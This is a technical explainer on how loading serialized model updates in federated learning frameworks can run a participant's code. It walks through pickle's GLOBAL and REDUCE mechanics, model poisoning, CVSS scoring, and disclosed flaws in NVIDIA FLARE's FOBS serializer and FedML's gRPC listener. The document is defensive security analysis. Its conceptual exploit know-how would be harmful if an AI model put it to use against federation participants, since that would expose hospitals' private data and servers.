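# Code execution through serialized models in federated learning

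## Why loading a participant's model can run the sender's code

In federated learning, several parties train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. Hospitals can use it to train a model on patient records that they may not share with each other, and Google has used it to improve word prediction on its phone keyboard. The parties exchange the model itself, which for this purpose is a long list of numbers called weights. Any party that trains, combines results or submits work is a participant. A client is a participant that trains on its own data and sends back an update, meaning its new weights or the changes to them. The server, which some software calls the aggregator, is the participant that collects and combines the updates.

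To send a model over a network, a participant converts its weights to bytes, and the recipient converts the bytes back into a model. Some of the file formats used for this can contain instructions that call functions on the machine that loads the file. A participant admitted to contribute weights can then run its own code on the other participants' computers, which is called remote code execution. Researchers have reported such flaws in several federated learning frameworks, including NVIDIA FLARE. Some other frameworks avoid most of the problem by sending plain arrays of numbers.

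### One round of federated averaging

The name and the standard algorithm both come from a group at Google. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, set out a procedure called federated averaging, which runs in rounds. At the start of a round the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends each of them the current weights, $w_t$. Client $k$ trains from that starting point on its own $n_k$ examples. It makes one or more passes over its data, and after each small batch it moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the model's error. It returns the result, $w_{t+1}^k$, and the server takes a weighted average:

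$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

If all $K$ clients take part, $n$ is the total number of examples they hold, so a client with more data has more influence.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C hold 100, 300 and 600 scans. Consider a single weight, which stands at 0.70 when the round begins. After training, A returns 0.90, B returns 0.60 and C returns 0.50. The server computes

$$0.1 \times 0.90 + 0.3 \times 0.60 + 0.6 \times 0.50 = 0.57$$

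An unweighted mean would have been 0.67 and would have counted A's 100 scans as much as C's 600. The server repeats the calculation for every weight in the model (one of the small image networks in the Google experiments had 1,663,370 weights) and sends out the new list when the next round starts.

In this arithmetic, an update is only a vector of numbers. The server receives it over the network as a string of bytes, and whether loading it can run the sender's code depends on how the server's software converts those bytes into the vector.

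### How a pickle file becomes a program

Serialization turns an object in a program's memory into bytes that can be stored or sent. Deserialization, or loading, rebuilds the object from those bytes. Developers usually want to save more than a model's weights. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, list as examples the model's architecture, its training arguments and its hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training. Pickle, Python's built-in serialization format, suits this purpose because it can store almost any Python object. The native format of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, builds on pickle, as do the Joblib and Dill formats.

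A loader can rebuild a list of numbers by reading it, but it may need to call a function to rebuild an object of a programmer-defined class. When Python saves such an object, pickle therefore lets the class supply a function and the arguments with which the loader should call it. A class can also run its own code to restore an object's state. The format allows side effects at load time by design. Python's *pickle* documentation gives a harmless example in which a text-reading object reopens its file during loading and reads forward to the line where it had stopped.

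Comments in Python's source code describe a pickle as "a program for a virtual pickle machine". The machine runs the program's instructions once, from first to last, and keeps its working objects on a stack. Most instructions add something to the top of the stack or take something off. The two that matter most here are GLOBAL, which finds a function or class by name, and REDUCE, which calls it with arguments that earlier instructions in the same file have put on the stack. The table traces a harmless file that prints a word and then produces a working model.

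| Instruction | What the loader does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL | finds Python's `print` function by name | `print` |
| a string instruction | adds the word "hello" | `print`, "hello" |
| TUPLE1 | wraps the word up as a set of arguments | `print`, ("hello") |
| REDUCE | calls `print`, and "hello" appears on the screen | the call's empty result |
| POP | discards that result | nothing |
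| many further instructions | build the named arrays of weights | the weights |
| STOP | returns the top object to the program that started the load | nothing |

A call that the sender puts in a pickle file can run before any of the model's weights exist in memory. The recipient's program makes a single request to load the file and regains control only after STOP, the pickle's last instruction, so any check on the number, shape or size of the weights comes after the call has run. An engineer can use a separate Python tool to list a pickle's instructions without executing them, but a server in the middle of a training round won't inspect the file this way before loading it unless someone has built in that step.

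Pickle stores a function such as `print` only by name, so the file contains none of the function's code and the recipient's machine must already have it. This offers little protection, because every Python installation includes functions that run operating-system commands or evaluate text as code. A file can name one of these functions and supply the text for it to run. The pickle machine has no loops, conditions or arithmetic of its own, but this hardly limits the sender, because the supplied text can include them.

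Python's maintainers know about this risk. Up to version 2.2, Python would not call certain functions during loading unless their authors had marked them as safe. Version 2.3, released in 2003, dropped those checks. Comments in a copy of the Python source hosted by Android call this "the abandonment of any pretense" that loading a stranger's pickle might be safe. Python's current advice is "Only unpickle data you trust." Hospitals that use federated learning will find this hard to follow, because they trust each other enough to train a model together but could not, or would not, share their data.

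Python's documentation also suggests signing pickles with a keyed checksum so that the recipient can detect whether an outsider altered the file in transit. If the attacker is a participant, the signature is genuine and shows only which participant sent the file. Mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both ends prove their identity with certificates, has the same limit.

Pickle is the plainest case, but Casey and colleagues also mark the HDF5 files of Keras, another machine-learning library, as unsafe, because a model in that format can include a layer that wraps an arbitrary function. They give the same rating to ONNX, an exchange format that works across programming languages. However, their ONNX attack hides text in the file's metadata and works only if the victim extracts that text and executes it, perhaps with a script from the attacker. That seems much less serious than a format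 in which loading the model is enough to run code.

### Who loads whose file

Casey and colleagues studied Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, where developers choose which models to download. In a federation, the software loads whatever arrives in each round without anyone choosing it, and the layout of the federation determines who receives files from whom. Schwermer, Mayer and Jacobsen (2024), in *Federated Computing*, distinguish three layouts: centralized, with one server; hierarchical, with a layer of intermediate machines; and peer-to-peer, with no central server. Together, these layouts give a file three routes.

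When clients send models to the server, it loads one file from every selected client in every round, so ten clients per round over a hundred rounds means a thousand loads. The server normally holds no raw training data, but it has the shared model, the credentials that identify it to the clients, and a working connection to each of them. It also has the latest updates. McMahan and colleagues point out that for a simple model based on word counts, the non-zero entries of an update can show exactly which words a user typed.

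An attack from the server on a client can reach the private data itself. On a phone, that may be everything the owner has typed, including, as McMahan and colleagues note, passwords and messages. In a hospital, the attacker may get the scans, the database credentials that the training program uses, and access to the internal network. The server's operator can carry out this attack, and so can anyone who has taken over the server. A single malicious client can therefore reach all the others by sending a harmful update to the server, then using the server to send harmful models to the other clients. Schwermer and colleagues put the usual size of a federation at up to a few hundred clients for organisations and up to thousands for personal devices.

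In a peer-to-peer federation, clients send files directly to each other, and each client combines what it receives. Each recipient holds private data and has connections to its peers, and there is no central point for inspecting the traffic. In a hierarchical federation, the intermediate machines act as both clients and servers, so they load files from the machines above and below them.

These routes weaken one of the original arguments for federated learning. McMahan and colleagues conceded that "some trust of the server coordinating the training is still required", but argued that the method could reduce security risks by confining the attack surface to the device, whereas training in a data centre exposes both the device and the cloud. They also gave an information-theoretic reason to think updates are safe to send: an update computed from a client's data can never contain more information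 than the data. Both points hold when participants exchange only numbers, but code that runs on the client can read the original records directly, without inferring anything from an update.

In the same paper, the Google group also suggested that clients could protect their privacy by sending updates through an anonymizing network such as Tor, because averaging does not require the server to know who sent which update. An operator who later discovers that an update contained hostile instructions would then have trouble finding out which participant to remove.

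### Poisoning changes the model, code takes the machine

Most research on malicious participants concerns model poisoning, a different attack in which a client sends harmful weight values. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides such attacks by their aim. An untargeted attack tries to make the shared model worse overall. A targeted attack leaves most behaviour unchanged but produces an output of the attacker's choice for selected inputs, for instance images containing a small trigger pattern. The attacker can compute bad weights directly or corrupt the local training data, say by swapping labels, so that ordinary training produces them.

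In the example of the three hospitals, if A sends 10.90 instead of the 0.90 that honest training would have produced, the average rises from 0.57 to 1.57. A's value is too high by 10, but the average rises by only 1 because A holds a tenth of the data. That may be enough to ruin the model, and plain averaging doesn't stop A from sending a still larger number. But A can act only through the sum, and it can affect only the model's predictions. Honest updates dilute its contribution, later rounds of training may erase it, and to plant a trigger, A has to find values that survive both.

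The attacker's code runs on the computer that loads the file, with the same permissions as the training program. It can copy files, steal keys, or install software that remains after training ends, and these actions need not leave a trace in the model. Operators who discover model poisoning can restore earlier weights and remove the client, but if an attacker's code has run on the server, they need to rebuild the server and issue new credentials to everyone who connected to it.

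Poisoning is not always less harmful than code execution. A diagnostic model poisoned to miss tumours when a trigger is present could injure patients even if no computer in the federation is compromised. However, an attacker who controls the server can also poison the shared model, because they can skip the averaging and write any value into it directly. Poisoned values alone don't let an attacker run code, because a value such as 10.90 cannot call a function once a loader has safely read it as a number.

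### Why robust aggregation comes too late

The usual protection against poisoning is an aggregation rule that resists extreme values. One such rule takes the median of each weight across clients. With A's false 10.90, B's 0.60 and C's 0.50, the median is 0.60, and A has achieved almost nothing. The trimmed mean sorts the values, drops the $k$ largest and $k$ smallest, and averages the rest; with $k=1$ it also gives 0.60 here. (Neither calculation takes account of how much data each hospital holds.)

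Other defences try to identify malicious clients. Dou and colleagues propose SafeFL, in which the server collects the shared models from the first rounds, uses them to generate an artificial dataset, and tests each client's model on that dataset. One version flags every client whose error is at or above the median, and another groups clients by error and looks for outliers. Dou and colleagues tested SafeFL against eleven poisoning attacks on five datasets and found that it identified malicious clients better than existing detection methods.

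All of these rules take the weights as input. The median sorts their values, and SafeFL runs the model. The server must therefore load the file it receives before it can apply the defence and take the average. With a format like pickle, the sender's code runs during loading. If the file from hospital A also contains honest weights, the defence will find nothing wrong with them and classify A as well-behaved. Whether or not the weights are honest, A's code may already have altered the defence, which runs on the same machine.

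The gap is easy to miss in how research papers state their assumptions. Dou and colleagues assume that malicious clients can "transmit arbitrary local models to the server", but they represent a local model as a vector, so the assumption covers only arbitrary vectors. When the software exchanges pickles, a client can send an arbitrary program. A defence against that has to work during or before loading, for example a loader that accepts only a short list of types, or a format such as safetensors that has no instruction for calling code.

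### How to read a CVSS vector

Public records of software flaws carry an identifier, the CVE number, and usually a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS. The system belongs to FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer-security response teams. Its specification for version 3.1 requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the reasoning too, in a compressed form called a vector. It has eight fields, each with a one-letter value. For a typical flaw in a federated learning server, the first three might be `AV:N/AC:L/PR:L`.

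AV:N means the attack works over a network, and AC:L means its complexity is low, so the attacker can expect it to succeed repeatedly. PR:L means the attacker needs low privileges beforehand. UI:N means no other person has to do anything, which fits software that loads updates automatically. S:U, for unchanged scope, means the damage stays within what one security authority controls; a sandbox escape would get S:C. The last three fields, C:H, I:H and A:H, record a high loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

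PR is the field to watch, because it records how far inside the federation the attacker must already be. It enters the score as a multiplier. For flaws with unchanged scope, FIRST adds an impact figure to an exploitability figure, caps the total at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place. Exploitability is

$$8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

With every other field as in the vector above, the impact figure is 5.87 and only the PR weight changes:

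| Privileges required | What the attacker has before the attack | Weight | Exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (PR:N) | no authorized access | 0.85 | 3.89 | 9.8, critical |
| Low (PR:L) | the rights of an ordinary user | 0.62 | 2.84 | 8.8, high |
| High (PR:H) | administrative control over the vulnerable software | 0.27 | 1.23 | 7.2, high |

In a federation, "none" would normally describe a stranger who can reach the server's network port, and "low" an enrolled client with a valid certificate. The boundary is a matter of judgment. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, notes in *Privileges Required* that an account attackers can create for themselves generally does not count as a privilege. By that reading, clients in a federation that anyone may join would be rated "none" rather than "low".

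Professional scorers also disagree about the "privileges required" field. For CVE-2024-24590, a pickle flaw in the experiment-tracking platform ClearML, the security company HiddenLayer entered "low" and the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entered "none", according to NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HiddenLayer as of 02/04/2025* (2025). All the other fields matched, so under the CVSS formula this one difference raises the score from 8.0 to 8.8.

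A lower score for an insider's attack makes sense for most software, where the need for an account keeps most attackers out. It can mislead the members of a federation, because they all have accounts and any of them may be the attacker. The difference between 9.8 and 8.8 reflects how many people could mount the attack, and the damage to the victim is the same in both cases. FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) warns more generally that the score measures severity and that an organisation should not use it alone to assess risk.

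Existing trust also affects the three impact fields, because the scorer must count only the access that the attacker gains through the attack. In FIRST's example, an attack that lets someone who could already read the data change it as well scores for integrity alone. If the recipient already allows a participant to run code on its machine, the pickle flaw therefore scores only for the access it adds, which in some federations is very little.

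## NVIDIA FLARE: from pickle to a restricted serializer that also failed

NVIDIA FLARE is an open-source federated learning framework that NVIDIA maintains with outside contributors. Organisations use it to train models built with PyTorch, TensorFlow, scikit-learn and other libraries. In 2022 its developers replaced pickle with their own serializer, which accepts far fewer kinds of object. In 2026 NVIDIA disclosed that a participant could run code through the replacement as well.

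### Two pickle flaws in the summer of 2022

Both 2022 flaws came from loading pickles, in different parts of the software. The earlier one concerned the certificate authority, which signs the certificates that the server and clients use to recognise each other. According to GitLab's *CVE-2022-31604* (2022), dated 1 July, FLARE sent the authority's credentials as pickles and loaded them without a safe deserialization method. A machine that received these credentials therefore had to run any code in the pickle before it could use them. NVIDIA fixed this in version 2.1.2.

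That fix left pickle in use elsewhere. A second flaw became public eight weeks later, on 29 August, and affected the objects that FLARE's machines send each other during normal operation. OSV's *CVE-2022-34668* (2022) attributes it to "Pickle usage" in every version before 2.1.4. Ecosyste.ms' *NVFLARE unsafe deserialization due to Pickle* credits Oliver Sellwood and Elias Hohl with finding the flaw and lists no workaround. Operators who could not upgrade had no setting to change, because FLARE received its messages by loading pickles.

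Both flaws scored 9.8 and were rated as requiring no privileges, though an enrolled client could presumably have exploited them more easily. The public entries do not explain how a message from an outsider would have passed FLARE's certificate checks and reached the loader, so the rating may err on the side of caution.

For the second fix, NVIDIA replaced pickle with MessagePack, a compact binary format that can represent numbers, text, true and false, raw bytes, lists, dictionaries and an empty value, but has no instruction for calling a function. As a result, FLARE could no longer send many objects without converting them first. NVIDIA supplied conversions for some of FLARE's own objects, and users had to turn anything else into bytes or into arrays from NumPy, the standard Python library for arrays of numbers. Using bytes could bring back the original flaw if a careless developer produced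 them with pickle and unpickled them at the other end.

### How FOBS takes an object apart and rebuilds it

FOBS, the Flare Object Serializer, does these conversions. NVIDIA's *Message Serialization* says that it "sacrifices convenience for security". Its functions have the same names as pickle's, so a programmer can switch between them by changing little more than the module name.

FOBS relies on small pieces of code called decomposers, each of which handles one type of object. A decomposer has one method that breaks an object into simpler parts and another that rebuilds the object from those parts. Before a program exchanges messages, it registers its decomposers by adding them to a table in memory that links each type to its decomposer. If FOBS has to send an object whose type has no decomposer, it stops with an error.

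NVIDIA's guide illustrates this with a class named `Simple`, which holds a number, a name and a time. MessagePack can store the number and the name directly but has no type for times, so the time needs a decomposer too, which FOBS includes. The table shows how such an object moves from one machine to another.

| Machine | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The program passes the object to FOBS | a `Simple` object holding 1, "foo" and a time |
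| Sender | The decomposer for `Simple` lists the contents | 1, "foo" and the time, with a label for `Simple` |
| Sender | The decomposer for times converts the third item | plain values only, with labels for both types |
| Sender | MessagePack encodes the values and labels | a string of bytes |
| Recipient | MessagePack decodes the bytes | the same plain values and labels |
| Recipient | The decomposer for times rebuilds the third item | 1, "foo" and a time |
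| Recipient | The decomposer for `Simple` calls the class with the three items | a new `Simple` object |

The last row shows that FOBS, like pickle, calls functions during loading. The sender of a pickle file can choose any function on the recipient's machine, whereas the original FOBS design requires the recipient's own developers to have registered the code that rebuilds each type. The sender supplies a label and some values. The table of decomposers therefore acts as an allowlist, and FOBS is safe to the extent that a sender cannot add to the table or bypass it.

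The safety of FOBS also depends on how each decomposer is written. NVIDIA allows a decomposer to convert an object directly into bytes by any method. A decomposer that used pickle for this step would be dangerous even if the recipient had registered it deliberately, because the sender would control the bytes that pickle loaded.

FLARE needs this machinery because it sends more than a list of weights. It puts the weights inside its own containers, along with other information that the training program uses, and applications can add their own types. FOBS therefore handles general objects, including sets, dates, settings and various internal records of the framework. Each additional type gives a sender another way to reach code on the recipient's machine.

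Writing a decomposer for every class is tedious, so FOBS has generic ones for enumerations and dataclasses, two common kinds of class with a regular structure. An enumeration is a type with a fixed set of named values, such as the phases of a training job. A dataclass is, roughly, a class that only holds data. According to NVIDIA's reference page *nvflare.fuel.utils.fobs.decomposer module*, both decomposers take the class as an argument, so each can rebuild an object of any suitable class that a program gives it.

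For the dataclass version, NVIDIA requires that creating an object have no side effects, such as writing a file or changing a global variable. A developer can follow this rule when choosing which classes to send, but the recipient gets the class name from the sender's message and cannot assume that a hostile sender has followed the rule.

### Version 2.5.0 lets the message name its decomposer

Registration was easy to get wrong because a developer who added a type had to register its decomposer in both the server's and the client's code before the first message, and omitting either registration broke the exchange. Version 2.5.0 removed much of this work. NVIDIA's *What's New* gives no release date, but its sample folders include a log file stamped August 2024, so the version probably came out around then.

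The release introduced auto-registration. When FOBS serialized an object, it stored the decomposer's class in the message, and the recipient's FOBS registered that decomposer on arrival, so a program that only received objects of a certain type no longer had to register a decomposer for it. If the sender had no decomposer for a class, auto-registration would also try treating the class as a dataclass, which NVIDIA said "works in most cases but not all."

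If a group of hospitals wanted to return a new kind of report with each update, the old scheme required the server's operator to add the matching registration to the server's program. The new scheme registered the report's decomposer when the first report arrived, provided the decomposer's code was present on the server. This saved work for research groups that changed their experiments every week.

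Auto-registration also let an incoming message add entries to the table of decomposers, which only the recipient's developers had controlled before. This brought FOBS closer to pickle, although it still called for a class that could serve as a decomposer, which is narrower than allowing any function. Its safety now depended on which classes a message could name and what happened when the recipient loaded them. NVIDIA's announcement mentions no restriction on either and introduces auto-registration as an enhancement to "the secure mechanism NVFlare uses".

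### What NVIDIA closed in version 2.7.0

NVIDIA removed auto-registration two feature releases later. *What's New in FLARE v2.7.0* lists the removal as a security fix, under the heading "Unsafe Deserialization - Function Call". FLARE instead registers a fixed list of decomposers automatically. Developers still do not have to register the common types, but a message can no longer add an arbitrary decomposer to the table.

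The same release replaced PyTorch's `torch.jit.load`, which reads TorchScript files containing a model's program and its weights, with a loader based on safetensors, a format that holds only named arrays and metadata. This second change mattered as much as the first, because a strict outer format does little good if the recipient then passes some of the bytes to a loader that accepts programs. NVIDIA also rewrote some administrative commands that had let an attacker insert instructions through search parameters, and reported fixing many similar issues.

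After these changes, FOBS checked the name of the decomposer in each message against its list, but did not check the name of the type that the decomposer was to rebuild.

### The unchecked type name

NVIDIA published the resulting flaw as CVE-2026-24186 on 28 April 2026, after fixing it in version 2.7.2. According to NVIDIA's *What's New in FLARE v2.7.2*, the flaw arose because FOBS's `Packer.unpack()` method took a `type_name` from the message and passed it to `load_class()` without validating it. The message's sender controlled that name.

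For most types this name would be harmless. The decomposer for times, for example, rebuilds times whatever else the message contains. But the generic decomposers rebuild whichever class they receive as an argument. A message could name the generic decomposer for dataclasses, which ships with FLARE and would pass the check introduced in 2.7.0. FOBS would then import whatever class the message gave as the type, even one that no one at the receiving end had intended to load.

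To import a class, Python loads the file that defines it and executes the file's top-level code. The generic decomposer then creates an object of the class and fills it with values from the message. Depending on the class, either step can have effects that the sender wants. NVIDIA does not publish the steps from a loaded class to a full attack, but it says that authenticated participants could "execute arbitrary Python code on the aggregation server". As with pickle, the code runs before the server has extracted any weights, so defences against poisoning act too late to stop it.

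The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-24186* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 8.8. Its vector matches that of the 2022 message flaw, except that the privileges required rose from "none" to "low". By that measure, an attacker now needed some privileges, but a successful attack would have as much impact as before. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added its own assessment the next day. It rated the technical impact as total, judged that attackers could not readily automate the attack, and recorded no exploitation.

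NVIDIA's release notes mention only attacks on the server. But FLARE uses FOBS for messages in both directions, and the CVE description refers simply to an attacker who sends a malicious message. A hostile or compromised server could probably have used the flaw against clients, which hold the private data. In FLARE's swarm learning, the sites take turns combining the updates, so the aggregating machine belongs to one of the participating hospitals.

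The CVE entry marks every version before 2.7.2 as affected, including releases that still used pickle and those that had FOBS but not yet auto-registration. The published description doesn't establish that the unchecked name existed in all of them. Operators have little reason to work out which releases had it, since the older ones have the other flaws described above.

### A guarantee in the wrong place

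NVIDIA's security overview for version 2.7.0 lists "Prevents arbitrary code execution during deserialization" as a property of FOBS. This was false, because version 2.7.0 had the type-name flaw. It would have been a fair description of the intended design, in which a recipient rebuilds only the types that its own developers have registered.

According to the overview, FOBS was meant to achieve this by raising errors for unsupported objects, so that unregistered or potentially unsafe objects "cannot be serialized". These errors are useful to honest developers, but serialization takes place on the sender's machine, where a malicious participant can alter the local copy of FOBS or write the bytes with another program. Restrictions on sending therefore don't protect the recipient, which must itself restrict what it loads.

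FLARE already had a part that worked this way. MessagePack cannot handle more than 4 gigabytes, so FOBS moves large arrays out of the main message into separate blocks. NVIDIA's *Decomposer for Large Objects* explains that each block needing special treatment carries a number from 1 to 127 that identifies its type. The framework itself defines only four types, which cover NumPy and PyTorch arrays, each stored as bytes or as a file. The recipient looks up the number among its registered decomposers and stops with an error if there is no match.

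The number on a block can only select code that the recipient has already registered for the purpose, even if the sender puts the wrong number there. The type name was free text, so a sender could use it to refer to any class that Python could find on the recipient's machine. Names let developers of different applications add types without first agreeing on numbers, but they also leave the recipient with many more possibilities to rule out.

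### The type allowlist and how developers extend it

Version 2.7.2 adds the missing check by comparing the type name with an allowlist before FOBS loads the class. FOBS refuses any type not on the list, which initially contains FLARE's own types. NVIDIA describes this check as independent of the one on decomposers, so a message that specifies an acceptable decomposer can still fail because of its type.

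The one exception is that FOBS skips the allowlist for types the recipient has already registered. This is reasonable, because registering a type is itself a decision to accept it, but an operator who reads only the allowlist will not see every type that FOBS can load.

Developers can get FOBS to accept an application's own types in several ways. One is to register dataclasses or enumerations by passing the classes themselves, which the program must import first. Any code that runs on import therefore runs when the developer chooses, usually at startup. Another is to call a public function, `add_type_name_whitelist()`, with the name of a class as text. The program then imports the class only when a message that refers to it arrives. NVIDIA provides the function for this delayed loading, which can save time and memory when an application has many types and uses few of them.

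In an example from FLARE's own code, NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.app_opt.monai.decomposers* (2026) adds 25 types from MONAI, a medical imaging library, to the allowlist, each by its full name. All 25 are enumerations or close to it, and they represent things like the phases of federated training and the kinds of weights a client may return. This is about as safe a use of the function as one could expect, since an enumeration lets the sender choose among values that a programmer fixed in advance.

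A more complex class needs more thought before its name goes on the list, because any participant can then make the recipient import it and create an object with contents the participant chooses. The current dataclass decomposer also rebuilds objects without running their constructor, the code that normally sets up a new object. According to NVIDIA's reference, it restores the stored attributes directly. This avoids side effects in the constructor but also skips any validation there.

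A class might record where a site has stored a temporary file, and its constructor might reject any path outside the temporary folder. Code that creates the object through the constructor can rely on that check, but a sender who supplies the attributes through FOBS could bypass it and set the path to another file. If the program later deletes the file at that path, the sender has chosen which file it deletes. The class looks harmless on its own, and the developer who added it to the allowlist might never have seen the code that deletes the file.

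FOBS's error message makes such additions more likely. When FOBS rejects a type, it raises an error that lists the functions for allowing it, including `add_type_name_whitelist()`. This helps a developer whose experiment has just stopped working, but it also makes adding the name the quickest way to get the experiment running again. The worst mistake would be to automate this step. A program that caught the error, read the type name from it and added it to the allowlist would let the sender choose which types are allowed, which was the original problem.

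An organisation can reduce these risks by treating each addition as a change to its security policy. It can keep the names in one reviewed file, prefer explicit registration where delayed loading isn't needed, and never build a name from data received over the network. The reviewer has to consider both what the class does and how the rest of the program uses the resulting object.

### What FLARE's certificates prove

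None of FLARE's several identity checks would have stopped a participant from using the type-name flaw. The checks begin before the federation starts, when a project administrator runs a provisioning tool that creates a root certificate authority and issues a certificate to each server, client and user. Each recipient gets a startup kit with the root certificate, its own certificate and the matching private key. The certificates last 360 days. The root authority signs the kits so that recipients can detect any alteration.

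FLARE uses mutual TLS by default, so the client and server each prove that they hold a key from a valid kit. Some organisations' networks do not permit this, often because a proxy has to terminate the encrypted connection. FLARE therefore has a second mechanism that does not depend on TLS. The client logs in with the credentials from its kit, and the server issues a token and a signature that binds the token to the client's identity. The client attaches its name, the token and the signature to every message, and the server validates them before it processes anything else.

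Suppose hospital A, a legitimate member, sends a message with a hostile type name. Its certificate is genuine because the administrator issued it, TLS protects the message from tampering in transit, and the signature confirms that the token belongs to A. The server correctly identifies hospital A as the sender and passes the message to FOBS, but none of these checks examines whether the contents are safe to load. Extending the signature to cover the whole message would not help, just as signing a pickle does not make it safe.

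The checks keep strangers out, which explains the lower score in 2026. How much protection they give depends on how hard it is to become a participant or impersonate one. NVIDIA acknowledges that the system's security depends on handling startup kits carefully. In the traditional procedure, the administrator generates everyone's private keys centrally and then delivers the kits separately, for example by secure file transfer or email, the two methods NVIDIA mentions. Anyone who gets a copy of a kit can act as that participant until the certificate expires or someone revokes it, and an intruder on a hospital's training machine would find a kit there.

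Administrators can also use the FLARE Dashboard, a website where members enter their details and download their kits after approval. NVIDIA disclosed a flaw in the Dashboard on the same day as the FOBS flaw. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-24178* (2026), someone who had not logged in could bypass the Dashboard's authorization by changing an identifier, and might then gain higher privileges or run code. It is unclear from the entry whether an attacker could obtain a startup kit this way. If so, a stranger could have become an authenticated participant, with the "low" privileges that the FOBS flaw's score lists as required, and then exploited that flaw.

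The server signs clients' identity tokens with its private key. An attacker who runs code with the server's permissions can also use that key, and could presumably issue valid tokens in the names of other clients. Investigators who read the logs would then see messages that appeared to come from hospital B or C.

NVIDIA also offers confidential computing, in which special hardware isolates a workload and produces evidence, called attestation, of which software is running. For the server, attestation has much the same limit as a certificate, because it would confirm that the server was running the approved version of FLARE, which contained the flaw. It could do more if the clients used it too, because a hospital would have to alter its client software to send a hostile message, and attestation should reveal the change. This would prevent the attack only if the credentials stayed inside the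 protected environment, since otherwise the hospital could use them from another program. In version 2.7.0, confidential computing was a technical preview that needed particular AMD processors and NVIDIA graphics chips, so few federations are likely to have had it.

### Changes since the allowlist

Version 2.7.2 also changed how FLARE transfers the weights of PyTorch models. The sender now writes arrays one at a time in the safetensors format, and each recipient downloads them at its own pace. NVIDIA made the change mainly to save memory. In a test with a 5-gigabyte model and four clients, it cut memory use by 20% to 50% on both sides. It also keeps the largest part of the exchange in a format that has no way to call code. The message that refers to the arrays still goes through FOBS, which had the type-name flaw. TensorFlow models still use the older method for their weights.

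The same release fixed a path traversal flaw in the component that retrieves files. A request containing `../`, which moves up a folder, could reach files outside the directory the operator meant to share. Reading a file this way does not run code, but on a server it might expose keys or stored models to an unauthorized participant.

The next feature release addresses some of the weaknesses around identity. NVIDIA's *What's New in FLARE v2.8.0* describes a new procedure in which each participant generates its own private key and sends the administrator only a certificate request. Private keys no longer have to travel between organisations, and a breach at the administrator would not expose them all. Projects can still use the older procedure. The release also ties authentication tokens to their origin, which should make a stolen token less useful, and tightens the permissions on private key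 files.

FLARE now also lets sites run each training job in its own Docker container or Kubernetes pod, which separates it from other programs on the same hardware, and give each job access only to the datasets for its own study. This may limit the damage when a loader fails, because code from a malicious message that runs in the job's process would initially have access to less. The job's container would not confine an attack on FLARE's parent process, which runs outside it, starts the jobs and communicates with the server.

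NVIDIA lists "safer deserialization" among the security changes in 2.8.0 without describing what it changed. Its guide to message serialization for version 2.8.1 also does not fully reflect the earlier fix. The guide still introduces FOBS as a secure mechanism, does not mention the type allowlist, and tells developers that FOBS handles all dataclasses automatically and that they "don't need to manually configure anything". A developer who follows that advice with a new dataclass can expect the recipient to reject it, and may first learn of the allowlist from the error message, which suggests extending it.

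## FedML: unauthenticated messages loaded with pickle

CVE-2026-5536 is a flaw in FedML, which, like NVIDIA FLARE, is an open-source federated learning library. It affects FedML up to version 0.8.9. Anyone who could open a network connection to the vulnerable service could send it a pickle, and FedML would load it. The flaw became public in the same month as the 2026 flaw in NVIDIA FLARE, which an attacker could exploit only with a participant's credentials.

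TensorOpera develops FedML for researchers and businesses. FedML's *Overview* describes Octopus, the edition for organisations, as a platform for "open collaboration from anywhere at any scale in a secure manner".

### From the network port to the loader

FedML can send messages in several ways, and the flaw is in the one that uses gRPC, a common system for calling functions on another machine over a network. To receive these calls, a program starts a gRPC server, which waits for connections on a numbered port. It is called a "listener" here because both the server and the clients in a federation can run one.

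The researcher who reported the flaw uses the name Ana10gy. As Ana10gy (2026), in *FedML-AI FedML <= 0.8.9 Remote Code Execution*, describes it, a message goes through these steps:

1. The listener accepts a connection on any of the machine's network interfaces, including one that faces the internet.
2. It uses what gRPC calls an insecure port, without TLS, and asks for no password, token or certificate.
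3. The sender calls a function named `sendMessage()` and supplies the message as bytes.
4. FedML passes those bytes directly to `pickle.loads()`, Python's function for loading a pickle from memory.
5. The pickle's instructions run, including any calls the sender has put there.
6. FedML gets back an object that it can examine for the first time.

*Understanding Communication Backends in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Ziashahabi, He and Avestimehr, 2026) lists the training round, the message type and the sender's ID among the things a legitimate message contains besides weights. If these all arrive in one pickle, FedML cannot read the ID until step 6. Checking it against a list of members would then be too late, and a stranger could put any ID in the message anyway.

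gRPC did not force this design on FedML. It normally encodes messages with Protobuf, a format for structured data that has no instruction for calling a function, and it supports TLS. FedML evidently used Protobuf as an envelope and put a pickle inside.

### Clients listen too

Ana10gy says the attack runs code on "the affected federated learning node", which could mean the server, a client or both. The way FedML addresses its messages suggests both. Users of *Federated-Learning-Research*, an academic project built on FedML's core code, must fill in a table of receivers' addresses, where receiver 0 is the server and receivers 1 and 2 are clients. They must also start every client before the server, which makes sense if the server begins by calling clients that are already listening.

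With FedML's gRPC option, each client listens for incoming connections. According to NVIDIA's *Communication Security*, FLARE's clients never need to accept a connection, because they make outgoing connections to the server. An outsider who wanted a hospital's scans would normally have to take over the FLARE server first and attack the hospital from there. With FedML's gRPC option, the outsider can attack the machine that holds the scans directly. A FedML federation of ten hospitals and a server would have eleven listeners, and each hospital's security would depend on its own network settings.

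FedML opens this port only when it uses gRPC to send messages. The library also supports MQTT, which passes messages through an intermediary called a broker; MQTT combined with Amazon's S3 storage service; PyTorch RPC, which is PyTorch's own remote-call system; and MPI, a standard for computing clusters. An example configuration from FedML selects MQTT with S3. An operator can check which option is in use on the `backend` line of the configuration file. Switching from gRPC to another option should close the port, but CVE-2026-5536 concerns only gRPC and is no evidence that the other options load data safely.

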